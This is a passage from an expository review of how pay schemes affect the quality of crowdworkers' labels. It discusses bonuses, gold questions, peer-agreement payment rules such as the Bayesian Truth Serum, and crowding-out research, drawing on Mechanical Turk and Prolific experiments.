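The first two standards are almost the same, because 25% of 20 typos is five. Yet workers told to find 25% found 1.9 more typos than those told to find five, a highly significant difference. Workers did not know how many typos there were, so those with the percentage target may have aimed higher to be safe. Workers may also have inferred from the fixed target how little would be enough to get paid, much as they did from the guarantee. Those with the fixed target seem to have read less carefully. They did not simply stop at the fifth typo, since they read as far into the article as the others.

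The size of the bonus also mattered. With the standard at 75%, a 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. Across bonuses of nothing, 5 cents, 50 cents and $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, and the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

### Pictures, handwriting and accents

Ho and colleagues then moved to a task closer to labelling, in which workers judged whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Half of the pairs had small differences. This time workers had to know their pay before accepting, and anyone who saw two versions of the job would take the better-paid one. To prevent this, Ho and colleagues first paid people 5 cents to agree to hear about future jobs. They then picked 800 of these people, split them at random into four groups, and let each group see only its own version.

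One group was paid 50 cents and another $1.50. A third accepted 50 cents and then learned that it would get $1 more, and a fourth could earn the extra $1 by getting 80% of the pairs right. The fourth group was the most accurate. The second and third were both more accurate than the first, by about the same amount, so the surprise itself added nothing. An earlier study on the freelance marketplace oDesk had found that a surprise raise worked better than the same pay announced in advance, but its jobs lasted three hours, compared with about nine minutes here.

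Bonuses improved accuracy much less on two transcription tasks. In the first, 220 workers copied out two handwritten passages. Some could earn a $1 bonus for getting 90% of the words right in one of the passages, but didn't know which one. Workers with no bonus were already 95.2% accurate, so there was little room for improvement. Even on the harder passage, the bonus raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 93.5%.

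In the second experiment, 400 workers transcribed ten short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference. Ho and colleagues also compared results word by word. The group with the 85% standard did better on 52 of the 97 words and the group with no bonus did better on 44, about what chance would produce. Workers had probably reached the limit of what they could hear.

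### Finding out in advance whether effort helps

Proofreading and comparing pictures are effort-responsive tasks, but the two transcription tasks apparently are not. Ho and colleagues used time spent as a stand-in for effort. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found and 0.17 more picture pairs judged correctly, while time and quality showed no significant relation in either transcription task. They recommend that requesters run a small pilot at flat pay before offering any bonus, plot each worker's time against the quality of the work, and consider a bonus only if quality clearly rises with time.

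As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, this is a correlation, and it can mislead in both directions. People who are good at spelling may also be more likely to check their work, so accuracy would rise with time spent even if a bonus would improve nobody's work. In the other direction, suppose practised workers take four minutes and get 90% right, while beginners take eight minutes and get 70% right. Both groups might do better with more time, but the slower group is less accurate, so the requester wrongly concludes that effort doesn't help. Four tasks are also a small basis for a general rule.

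A requester can better test the effect of effort by asking a random half of the pilot workers to recheck their answers before submitting. If their labels are more accurate than the other half's, the extra effort improves accuracy. The most direct way to test the bonus is to offer it to a random half of the workers.

### A model of the worker's choice

Ho and colleagues explain their results with a short formula. A worker chooses the level of quality, q, that gives the highest value of

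U(q) = p·Pr(base | q) + b·Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here U(q) is what the job is worth to the worker at quality q, p is the base pay and b is the bonus. Pr(base | q) and Pr(bonus | q) are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of that quality. The last term, c(q), is the cost to the worker in time and effort, which can be negative for someone who enjoys doing the job well. The formula assumes that better work never lowers the chance of payment.

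In the standard economic model, base pay is certain. Allowing workers to doubt that they will receive it explains two of the results. If base pay is guaranteed and there is no bonus, U(q) is p − c(q), and the worker picks the quality that takes the least effort. Without the guarantee, work below that quality takes at least as much effort and is no more likely to earn the pay, so the worker never goes lower and may go higher.

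Higher flat pay works in a similar way. Raising p by an amount d adds d·Pr(base | q) to the value of each quality level q. Higher-quality work is at least as likely to be paid, so its value rises at least as much, and the worker either keeps the same quality or improves it. If workers are certain of being paid, every level gains the same amount and their choice doesn't change. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is why most earlier experiments found no effect of flat pay, since their tasks were easy enough for workers to do well anyway or had instructions that left less doubt about what the requester would accept.

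The proofreading data fit that last prediction badly. Among workers with guaranteed base pay, those who also got the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more typos than those who did not, even though none of their pay depended on quality. They may not have believed the guarantee, or they may have worked harder because they felt well treated, an effect the formula leaves out.

For the bonus, take the simple case of a worker who can be either careful or careless. Let A be how much being careful raises the chance of base pay, B how much it raises the chance of the bonus, and C the extra cost of being careful. The bonus changes the worker's behaviour only if

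p·A < C < p·A + b·B

If C is below the left-hand side, the worker is careful even without a bonus. If C is above the right-hand side, the bonus is too small to justify the extra effort. In this invented example, base pay is 50 cents, being careful raises the chance of acceptance from 85% to 95%, and the worker values the extra effort at 30 cents.

| Offer | Chance of the bonus, careless → careful | What being careful earns | Is the worker careful? |
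|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | none | 5 cents | No |
| $1, reachable standard | 20% → 60% | 45 cents | Yes |
| 5 cents, same standard | 20% → 60% | 7 cents | No |
| $1, very low standard | 95% → 99% | 9 cents | No |
| $1, near-perfect standard | 0% → 3% | 8 cents | No |

The smallest bonus that works at the reachable standard is 25 ÷ 0.4, or about 63 cents. The formula accounts for the transcription results as well. Easy handwriting takes so little effort to copy that workers do it well without a bonus. Listening harder to the accents barely raised the chance of reaching the standard, so B was close to zero and no affordable bonus could have helped. The formula also fits the wheelchair-access study, where the accuracy bonus made a clear difference only for workers whose instructions told them what counted as a right answer.

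### Why earlier experiments disagreed

In 2011 Christopher Harris had Mechanical Turk workers rate 48 résumés for three management jobs and compared their ratings with those of a recruitment director. Workers earned 6 cents per rating. Some could earn another 6 cents for each rating that matched the director's, some were told they would lose 3 cents for each that did not, and some faced both. Harris used F1, which runs from 0 to 1, to score how well each group picked out the good candidates.

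| Pay scheme | F1 |
|---|---|
| Flat pay | 0.38 |
| Bonus for matching | 0.63 |
| Deduction for not matching | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.62 |

The bonus doubled the pay for a rating, and workers offered any of the incentives spent longer on each résumé, so the result fits the model. The size of the gain is less certain. Each scheme ran as a separate job, so the better offer may have attracted or kept better workers. The answer key was one recruiter's judgment, so part of the gain may have come from workers guessing what a recruiter would say, which is fine if the requester wants that recruiter's opinion.

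Shaw and others found that a 3-cent bonus on 30 cents of base pay had little effect. The bonus was about the same proportion of base pay as the 5-cent offer that failed in the proofreading study.

In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found that bonus size made no significant difference to effort or quality when workers did two tasks in a row for the same bonus. The Mechanical Turk workers had either to click a moving button at least 400 times in three minutes or to find five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for success.

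Even the smallest of these bonuses was four times the base pay, and every group was offered one. The experiment therefore can't show whether bonuses help, only that a 32-cent bonus was no better than a 4-cent one. Ho and colleagues argue that 4 cents may have been enough to get workers' full effort, which would fit the shrinking gains in their own study.

Yin and colleagues also changed the bonus between the two tasks, and this did affect accuracy. Between the first pair of pictures and the second, workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 0.30 more differences, out of five, than workers who had 4 cents both times. Those whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 did worse than the same comparison group by 0.62. Yin and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the first bonus sets what workers consider fair. They dropped the roughly one in five workers who could not say afterwards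 whether the bonus had changed, so the effect on a full workforce is probably smaller. Still, a requester who offers a generous bonus in a pilot and then cuts it for the main job may get worse labels than if the bonus had been low from the start. Ho's formula cannot explain this because it includes only the current bonus.

The same experiment shows why time spent may be a poor measure of effort. Workers whose bonus rose spent about 90 seconds longer on the second pair of pictures than workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents, regardless of the size of the increase, but only those with the largest increase found significantly more differences.

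### Piece rates, targets and lotteries

*What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) compared many incentives on one task by randomly assigning 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers to 18 groups of about 550. Every worker got $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored one point for each pair. The costs below are estimates from the average scores.

| Extra pay | Average points | Extra pay per worker |
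|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | $0 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1 to 2 cents |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | 20 cents |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 85 cents |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | $2.17 |
| 40 or 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | about 2,150 | at most 40 or 80 cents |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 20 cents |
| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 | 19 cents |

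The first 20 cents bought about 500 extra points, or 4 cents per hundred. Raising the rate from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points bought another 146 points at about $1.35 per hundred. A 40-cent bonus for reaching 2,000 points got about as much work as a rate of 4 cents per 100 points for less than half the money, because workers close to the target had a strong reason to reach it.

In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, paying workers 1 cent per 1,000 points raised effort by 24% compared with no extra pay. Economists and psychologists have long worried that a very small payment can reduce effort by replacing a worker's own motivation, and about 35% of the 208 academic experts asked for forecasts expected this rate to reduce effort. Key-pressing gives people little enjoyment to lose, so the result may not apply to more interesting work.

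The experiment measured how many times workers pressed keys, which anyone can increase by trying harder, so its gains are probably larger than a requester should expect on labels that need judgment or knowledge. Its comparisons between payment schemes are more useful. Workers did less when their pay was uncertain than when they were sure to get the same average amount. They did slightly more when told that 40 cents was already theirs and that they would lose it if they missed the target than when offered 40 cents for reaching it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

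### How researchers set bonuses in practice

Researchers rarely test the bonuses they offer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from an AI system. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, nearly always with amounts set by rule of thumb, and only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. One study paid $1 plus a $5 bonus for getting more than 65% right, while another paid 5 cents for each correct prediction and took away 2 cents for each wrong one. The few studies that deliberately varied the stakes got conflicting results, though they used different tasks and measured different things.

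Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers state what behaviour they want, set a fair base pay, choose the bonus and its measure, ask workers what they thought of the pay, and then consider how the pay may have affected the results. They applied these steps to two published studies but did not rerun either, so the method is still untested. One of the studies had paid £8 an hour plus 20p for each correct answer. Average earnings were £8.44, so the bonus made up about 5% of pay, a smaller share than the 5-cent bonus on 50 cents that had almost no effect on proofreaders' work.

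### How bonuses go wrong

A standard that is hard to reach gives weak workers little reason to try. With the bonus for getting 16 of 20 picture pairs right, improving from 60% to 80% accuracy raises a worker's chance of earning it from 5% to 63%, but improving from 50% to 60% adds only about 4 percentage points. If the standard is easy to reach, workers can stop trying once they have met it. In the key-pressing experiment, the groups with a target of 2,000 points could see their scores as they worked, and they slowed down markedly in the last three minutes, after many had passed the target. Hiding the score, or checking items throughout the batch, makes it harder for workers to ease off early.

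An accuracy bonus can also reward the wrong behaviour. If 95% of comments are harmless, a worker who clicks "harmless" every time will earn any bonus for 90% accuracy. Kaur and colleagues point out a similar problem when workers see AI suggestions, since an accuracy bonus may encourage them to accept whatever the system suggests. A requester can pay more for correct answers on items the system gets wrong, but this gives workers a reason to disagree with it. For rare categories, scoring the gold questions in each category separately solves much of the problem.

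Gold questions lose their value when workers recognise them, and a bonus gives workers a reason to share them. If each worker sees 10 gold questions drawn at random from a pool of 50, ten workers who share their questions will together have seen about 89% of the pool. With a pool of 500, they will have seen about 18%. A larger pool takes more work to build because somebody has to settle the answer to every question.

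Liu, Cai and colleagues studied bonuses of this kind for preference comparisons in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). They conclude that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary items. In an experiment on Prolific, such questions revealed workers' behaviour better than instructions planted to catch people who weren't reading. Both requirements are hard to meet at once, because pairs with an obvious winner tend to look different from the close calls that make up much of a preference job.

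Their analysis also shows why checking a few more items may not help much. In ordinary statistical testing, the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. When workers adjust their effort to the test, the equivalent quantity shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items checked. The analysis assumes that workers dislike risk. If they did not, checking a single item would in theory be enough, because the requester could attach a large enough bonus to it.

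Real workers do bear that risk, and it can be large. The picture task took about nine minutes, so a worker made about $3.40 an hour from the 50 cents alone and about $10.20 with the bonus. The answer on a single pair could determine whether a worker got the bonus. Someone who judges 80% of pairs correctly would miss it 37% of the time through bad luck.

Paying 5 cents for each correct pair instead of $1 for reaching 16 would make earnings much steadier. A worker who is 80% accurate would average 80 cents and would usually earn within about 9 cents of that. But the average reward for raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would fall from 58 cents to 20, and someone who guessed every answer would still earn about 50 cents. A requester who keeps the all-or-nothing bonus should set base pay high enough to be a fair wage without the bonus.

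The last problem is that one wrong answer in the key can cost careful workers their bonus. Suppose the bonus requires at least nine correct answers on ten gold questions with two options each. A worker who is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance of earning it, but only a 43% chance if one of the ten gold answers is wrong. Workers can challenge a bad gold question only if the requester tells them which ones they missed, but this also makes it easier for them to share the gold questions with each other. One compromise is to retire a batch of gold questions at regular intervals, publish the answers, and pay anyone who lost a bonus to a mistake in the key.

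Some researchers avoid disputes by announcing a strict pay rule and then paying everyone in full anyway. Harris told workers that wrong ratings would cost them money but never cut anyone's pay. Kaur and colleagues describe a study that promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of its workers and paid it to all of them. If a requester does this repeatedly, workers learn that the rule isn't enforced.

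Withholding a bonus is milder than rejecting work. On Mechanical Turk, a worker who missed a bonus still received the base pay and kept the same approval rating. Liu and colleagues quote a worker on the labelling platform Outlier who describes people trying to cheat, then complaining that the platform removed them without pay. A client cannot always tell from the labels who cheated and who honestly misread the instructions, so a missed bonus is a safer penalty than lost wages.

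## Paying for careful work when no right answer is known

An accuracy bonus requires an answer key, and most preference comparisons have none. Requesters usually use peer-agreement payment instead, which pays workers based on how their answers compare with other workers' answers. Requesters can also check a few comparisons whose answer is almost certain, or repeat a question to see whether a worker gives the same answer.

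### Paying for matching answers

The simplest scheme pays a worker whenever their answer matches that of another worker picked at random. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built an online game on this principle, in which two strangers saw the same image and scored when they typed the same description. The game produced image labels cheaply, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, explains that it discourages specific answers. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, for example, does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

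The same thing can happen in a preference comparison. Suppose a worker notices that the more polished of two answers contains a false claim, and expects 70% of other workers to miss it. With a bonus of 10 cents for a match, choosing the polished answer earns 7 cents on average and choosing the accurate one earns 3. The bonus pays workers to guess the majority view and penalizes most the workers who know more than the majority. If all the workers click the left-hand answer, they also collect the full bonus without reading anything.

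### Subtracting agreement by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a scheme that pays nothing for blind agreement. It pairs each worker with another and compares their answers on an item that both labelled. It then subtracts the agreement one would expect from their answers to other items, much as Cohen's kappa does. For items with two possible answers, A and B, the score is

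score = m − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

Here m is 1 if the two workers agree on the shared item and 0 if they don't, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of each worker's other items on which that worker chose A. The two sets of other items must not overlap.

Suppose two careful workers compare pairs of answers, A and B. The better answer is equally likely to be either one, and each worker independently picks it 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Each picks A half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50, and subtracting it gives each worker an average score of 0.18. If both always click A, they always agree, but chance agreement is also 1, so they score 0.

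If both workers instead skip the reading and pick the longer answer, they always agree on the shared item. The longer answer is A half of the time, so the amount subtracted is still 0.50. Each worker scores 0.50, nearly three times the score for careful reading. The table gives the average scores if the longer answer is the better one 60% of the time.

| What the worker does | Partner reads carefully | Partner picks the longer answer |
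|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Picks the longer answer | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Always clicks A | 0 | 0 |

Each worker does best by doing what their partner does, whether that is reading carefully or using the shortcut. Economists call both outcomes equilibria, because neither worker gains by changing their behaviour alone. But workers earn more, with less effort, when both use the shortcut.

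The payments can be large. Suppose a worker values the effort of reading both answers at 25 cents. With a careful partner, reading earns 0.12 points more than the shortcut, so the requester must pay at least 25 ÷ 0.12 cents, or about $2.08, per point. Two careful workers then earn about 37 cents each per item, and two who share the shortcut earn $1.04 each. Some scores will also be negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every item to prevent negative payments, but at this rate a worker who always clicks A would earn $2.08 an item.

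Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium of their scheme and that no other equilibrium pays workers more. The proof assumes that workers who make no effort do no better than a coin flip, so they have no shared basis for agreement. But lazy workers can agree by judging length, formatting or tone.

The proof also assumes that each item has a right answer, even though the requester doesn't know it. That assumption fits a question such as whether an image is obscene better than it fits a matter of taste. Suppose 70% of workers like brief answers, 30% like detailed ones, and workers compare pairs containing one of each. A worker who prefers detail and says so matches a random partner 30% of the time and scores 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, but would score +0.20 by pretending to prefer brevity.

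### Shared shortcuts and a few checked answers

The shortcut problem affects every scheme of this type. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. Every student can see an essay's length, layout and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee that careful, honest work pays best if it calculates pay from workers' reports alone and the requester does not know in advance how honest reports would be distributed. A shortcut can produce the same pattern of reports as careful judgment, or a pattern that pays more. If the two patterns pay the same, workers are better off with the shortcut because it takes less effort. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that workers on a given job will find a shortcut and settle on it.

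One remedy is to have a trusted person judge a random sample of the items and pay workers for matching that person's judgment. For the unchecked items, the requester can pay a flat rate or pay workers for agreeing with each other. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, flat pay never requires more checks than any agreement scheme of the relevant kind that they knew of, even though agreement pay uses extra information. If everyone else is using a shortcut, agreement pay rewards a worker for joining in, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of careful work. Flat pay adds no such reward, so careful work can be the best choice whatever other workers do.

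The smallest share of items to check follows from the cost of effort, as in the formula for accuracy bonuses:

share checked = cost of being careful ÷ extra reward for being careful on a checked item

Suppose a careful worker matches the trusted judge 80% of the time and someone using the shortcut matches 60% of the time. If each match on a checked item pays $5, the careful worker earns an average of $1 more per checked item. A worker who values the extra effort at 25 cents per item will be careful only if the requester checks at least a quarter of the items. A $10 reward halves the number of checks needed, but a careful worker still averages $1 in rewards per item labeled.

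The theorem counts only the checks and treats the rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or points. A requester who pays in cash has to weigh the cost of checks against that of larger rewards. Gao and colleagues say that a system of checks and flat rewards worked well over three years in a large university class. Such a system would be harder to use for preference comparisons, because the trusted judge's view is often just another preference.

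### Peer-agreement payment in experiments

In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled test of whether people find these equilibria, using a game on Mechanical Turk that they describe in *Trick or Treat*. They told players they had received a sweet from one of two houses, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player saw only their own sweet and reported its type to a clown, who paid players according to how their reports compared. Everyone in a group had visited the same house, so honest reports tended to match.

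A total of 1,988 people played 861 games, mostly of 20 rounds. They earned $1 plus their average payment per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. The researchers changed the payment rule between groups:

| Payment rule | Games that settled on everyone giving the same report | Games that settled on honest reports | Players who were honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, most of all on M&M's | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% | about 15% |
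| Matching pays $1.50 on either sweet | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% | not given |
| Four players, no stable outcome in which all give the same report | none | none | 20% |
| Four players, identical reports pay only 15 cents | under 2% | none | 16% |
| Flat 90 cents, playing alone | not applicable | not applicable | about 67% |

Under the rule that favoured M&M's, players averaged $1.13 a round, compared with the $0.91 they would have averaged by reporting honestly. With this more profitable strategy, their reports gave the clown almost no information. The four-player rules stopped most groups from coordinating but did not make players honest. Under the rule in the third row, more than half of the players reported almost at random, possibly because they found the rule confusing.

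The game was a hard test for peer-agreement payment. Players saw a summary of the others' reports after every round, which made coordination easy, and the instructions said that claiming the wrong sweet was acceptable. The flat-pay players had no partners to coordinate with, so they differed from the other groups in more than pay. Above all, honesty took no effort because players only had to report what was on the screen. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer-agreement payment may do harm when honesty is as easy as gaming the scheme, and may suit work in which honesty takes much more effort.

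An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022), which Lehmann describes, used a task that did take effort. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and could draw a marble from the true box as evidence if they first did an unpaid task. Some got flat pay, some were paid for a correct guess, and some could bet on what other participants would answer. The bettors did the unpaid task more often than those on flat pay, but less often than those paid for correct guesses. The extra evidence made guesses more accurate. So peer-based pay can increase effort, at least when participants have no obvious shortcut they could all take.

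Lehmann also reviews a study by Karger and others (2021) of 1,284 people on Prolific. The study paid some participants for making forecasts close to those of a separate group of highly skilled forecasters. These participants were more accurate than people on flat pay and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcome. But the skilled forecasters were themselves rewarded for accuracy, so this scheme was closer to paying workers to match a trusted judge than to paying them to match each other.

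### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a payment rule for questions with no verifiable answer. Under this rule, the Bayesian Truth Serum, each worker gives an answer and also estimates what share of other workers will give each answer. Workers earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for giving answer k is

log(actual share choosing k ÷ predicted share choosing k)

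where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's estimates. Workers also earn a separate score for estimating accurately.

Suppose 30% of workers prefer the detailed answer, but the group predicted only 20%. Workers who chose the detailed answer score log(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, while those who chose the brief answer score log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Paying workers for agreeing with each other would have favoured the brief answer. The scheme relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes detailed answers will tend to think this taste is more common than others believe, and so will expect a good score for an honest answer.

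The rule is hard to use in ordinary labelling. It needs many workers per item, but requesters usually buy only a few labels. With three workers, the actual share choosing an answer can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. Workers also need extra time to give the estimates, and the theory assumes that they start from the same beliefs about the group. As with simpler schemes, some dishonest equilibria pay at least as much as honesty.

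In most experiments, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain the scoring, so the results show the effect of this reassurance rather than of the rule itself. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it improves answers slightly but consistently. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying for each recognised name led people to claim more invented ones, but the reassurance removed almost all of that increase. In another of their experiments, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings if asked. Those given the reassurance said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when they had to give real money.

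These results are mainly about honesty, but an honest worker comparing two long chatbot answers may still not have read them properly. The most relevant experiment on labelling, by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), compared fourteen financial and social incentives for workers analysing the content of a website. Workers with no special incentive got an average of 2.08 answers right. The Bayesian Truth Serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers improved on this the most. According to Lehmann, the Truth Serum reassurance produced more accurate answers than a conventional reward for accuracy.

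Both successful incentives made workers think about what others would answer with money at stake, which may have led them to look at the website more carefully. If so, the scoring formula itself may not have mattered. The scheme also brought no significant gain in Mitra and colleagues' experiment among workers who had already been screened.

Field evidence is modest. Lehmann cites a 2023 study of clickworkers and a trial of student grading. Both tested a related scheme after explaining its basic features and found small but statistically significant improvements. On Swissnoise, an experimental opinion-polling platform, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer-based payment performed about as well as prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of future events. But Lehmann judges the evidence as a whole too weak to recommend these schemes for practical use yet. Telling workers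 that honest answers earn the most also carries an ethical risk, because this is true only if others are honest too and the theory's assumptions hold. In at least one study honest answers did not earn the most, and workers who discover this may stop believing the requester's instructions.

### Payment rules for comparisons

*Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes a payment scheme for comparison data in which each worker needs to judge only one pair. It relies on the idea that if answer A is better than answer B, a third answer, C, should beat B more often than it beats A. A worker who says that A beats B therefore earns a bonus if another worker says that C beats B, and pays a penalty if someone else says that C beats A. A worker who always chooses the first answer earns nothing on average.

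This rule also fails when workers share a shortcut. If all three workers judge by length and the three answers differ in length, their comparisons will be perfectly consistent. They will earn nearly three times as much on average as workers who find the better answer 80% of the time, the same ratio as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

Gold questions can catch shortcuts if the requester can find comparisons with a clear winner. Liu and colleagues use a reward model, a system that learns from earlier preference labels to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Their method has three steps:

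1. The reward model estimates the probability that people will prefer the first answer in each pair.
2. The requester picks the pairs for which that probability is furthest from 50%.
3. Experts can then remove any unsuitable ones.

They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched the human labels more than 90% of the time for the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. Because the pairs come from the job itself, they look like ordinary work.

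Liu and colleagues compared gold questions with planted instructions in a Prolific experiment with 90 participants. For each type of check, they compared people who passed every check with people who missed at least one, measuring both groups' accuracy on the remaining items. The difference was larger for the gold questions.

Ninety people is a small sample for this purpose. If half of them saw each type of question and half of those made a mistake, each group would have only 22 or 23 people. If accuracy typically varied by 15 percentage points between people, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups would be about 9 points either way. The experiment also compared two types of check rather than a bonus with no bonus, so it does not show that paying people to pass gold questions improves their work. The accuracy measure was agreement with the dataset's existing labels,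 so a careful person with unusual tastes would have counted as inaccurate.

The reward model may also have learned the shortcuts of earlier workers. If those workers favoured long answers, the model's most confident predictions will be for pairs in which one answer is much longer, and a worker who always picks the longer one will pass the check. The requester can prevent this by choosing gold pairs so that the shorter answer is clearly better in half of them. The shortcut then gets only half of the pairs right.

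### All-or-nothing bonuses or pay per correct answer

A requester with good gold questions still has to decide how workers' scores on them determine pay. With an all-or-nothing bonus, adding gold questions brings only slow gains, because workers adjust their effort to the test.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the score. They calculate how far each falls short of an ideal in which the requester could see the quality of the work directly. Raising the number of checked items from 10 to 100 reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 4.5 with the all-or-nothing bonus and by a factor of 10 with steadily rising pay. No other form of contract improves faster than steadily rising pay as the number of checks grows.

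This result favours paying a few cents per correct gold answer once a requester has many gold questions. It describes how the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks grows, so it does not show which contract is better with only ten checks. It also depends on workers being able to adjust their effort gradually. An earlier analysis by Frick and others (2023) assumed instead that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort, such as careful or careless, and found the all-or-nothing bonus to be best.

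### Checking workers against themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* also proposes monitoring workers by their self-consistency instead of their agreement with experts. The simplest check is to show a worker the same pair again later and see whether the answer changes. Someone who prefers detailed answers can pass this check even if everyone else prefers brief ones. Suppose a worker has firm tastes but clicks at random on half the items. Both answers will be careful on only a quarter of the repeated pairs, and on the rest they will match by chance half the time, so the worker will be consistent on 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of them. A worker who is careful on 80% of the items will be consistent on 82%.

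Liu and colleagues find that self-consistency can identify careless workers with fewer checks than expert review in some conditions, because experts have their own tastes. But a worker who always picks the longer answer is also consistent. So is one who always clicks A, unless the requester swaps the two answers when repeating the pair. The requester therefore also needs gold pairs in which the longer answer is worse. The requester should space repeats far enough apart that workers do not recognise them, and should not penalise a few changed answers, because people change their minds about close calls.

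## Telling workers what the work is for

Bonuses and checks encourage care only where the requester can measure it. Requesters can also try to make workers want to do the job well by telling them what it is for. This appeals to intrinsic motivation, the willingness to work because a task is interesting or seems worthwhile, apart from the pay. *More than fun and money*, a survey of 431 Mechanical Turk workers, found that pay strongly affected how much time people spent on the platform, but that enjoyment, including autonomy and variety in the tasks, mattered more to many of them.

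For a job like labelling photographs of building entrances, the requester might write any of these:

| Presentation | What the worker reads |
|---|---|
| No context | "Label each photo." |
| Stated purpose | "Your labels will train software that predicts which buildings a wheelchair user can enter." |
| Named beneficiary | "We are collecting these labels for a disability charity", followed by its name |
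| Praise and feedback | "Thank you. You spotted the step in nine of the last ten photos that had one." |

Knowing the purpose can also change the labels. Workers who know that the software will send wheelchair users to a door may mark a doubtful ramp as blocked to be safe. Requesters who want this should say so in the instructions, because workers will otherwise draw different conclusions from the same purpose.

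### Crowding out

Some psychologists argue that paying people can weaken the motivation they already had, an effect known as crowding out. In 1971 Edward Deci let students play with a puzzle in three sessions. In the second session he paid one of two groups for solving it. In the third session, when neither group could earn anything, the students he had paid spent less time on the puzzle than the others.

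In *Pay Enough*, a 1998 working paper published as an article in 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini looked for a similar effect while people were still being paid. They gave 160 students 60 shekels each for turning up to a 45-minute quiz of 50 questions. Three of the four groups could also earn money for each correct answer.

| Extra pay per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
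| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

At the lowest rate, a perfect score would have added 5 shekels to the 60. Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern among 90 pairs of teenagers who collected door to door for charity. Pairs with no share of the money collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs promised 1% and 219 for pairs promised 10%.

The differences between no pay and the smallest pay both narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance. Chance alone would produce gaps as large 9% and 10% of the time. In the quiz, much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 with no extra pay. Without these students, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, which could easily differ by chance. Still, getting the same result in two such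 different tasks is notable.

People who set the pay may not foresee the problem. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students 1 shekel for each answer that a partner got right and asked whether they wanted to give the partner 0.1 shekels of it, and 46 chose to pay.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn them. The effect was about half as large or less on how interesting people said the activity was, whereas praise increased motivation.

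A review by Cameron and Pierce concluded that the harm rewards do to intrinsic motivation was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called that review seriously flawed in their paper *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education*. The other side replied in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

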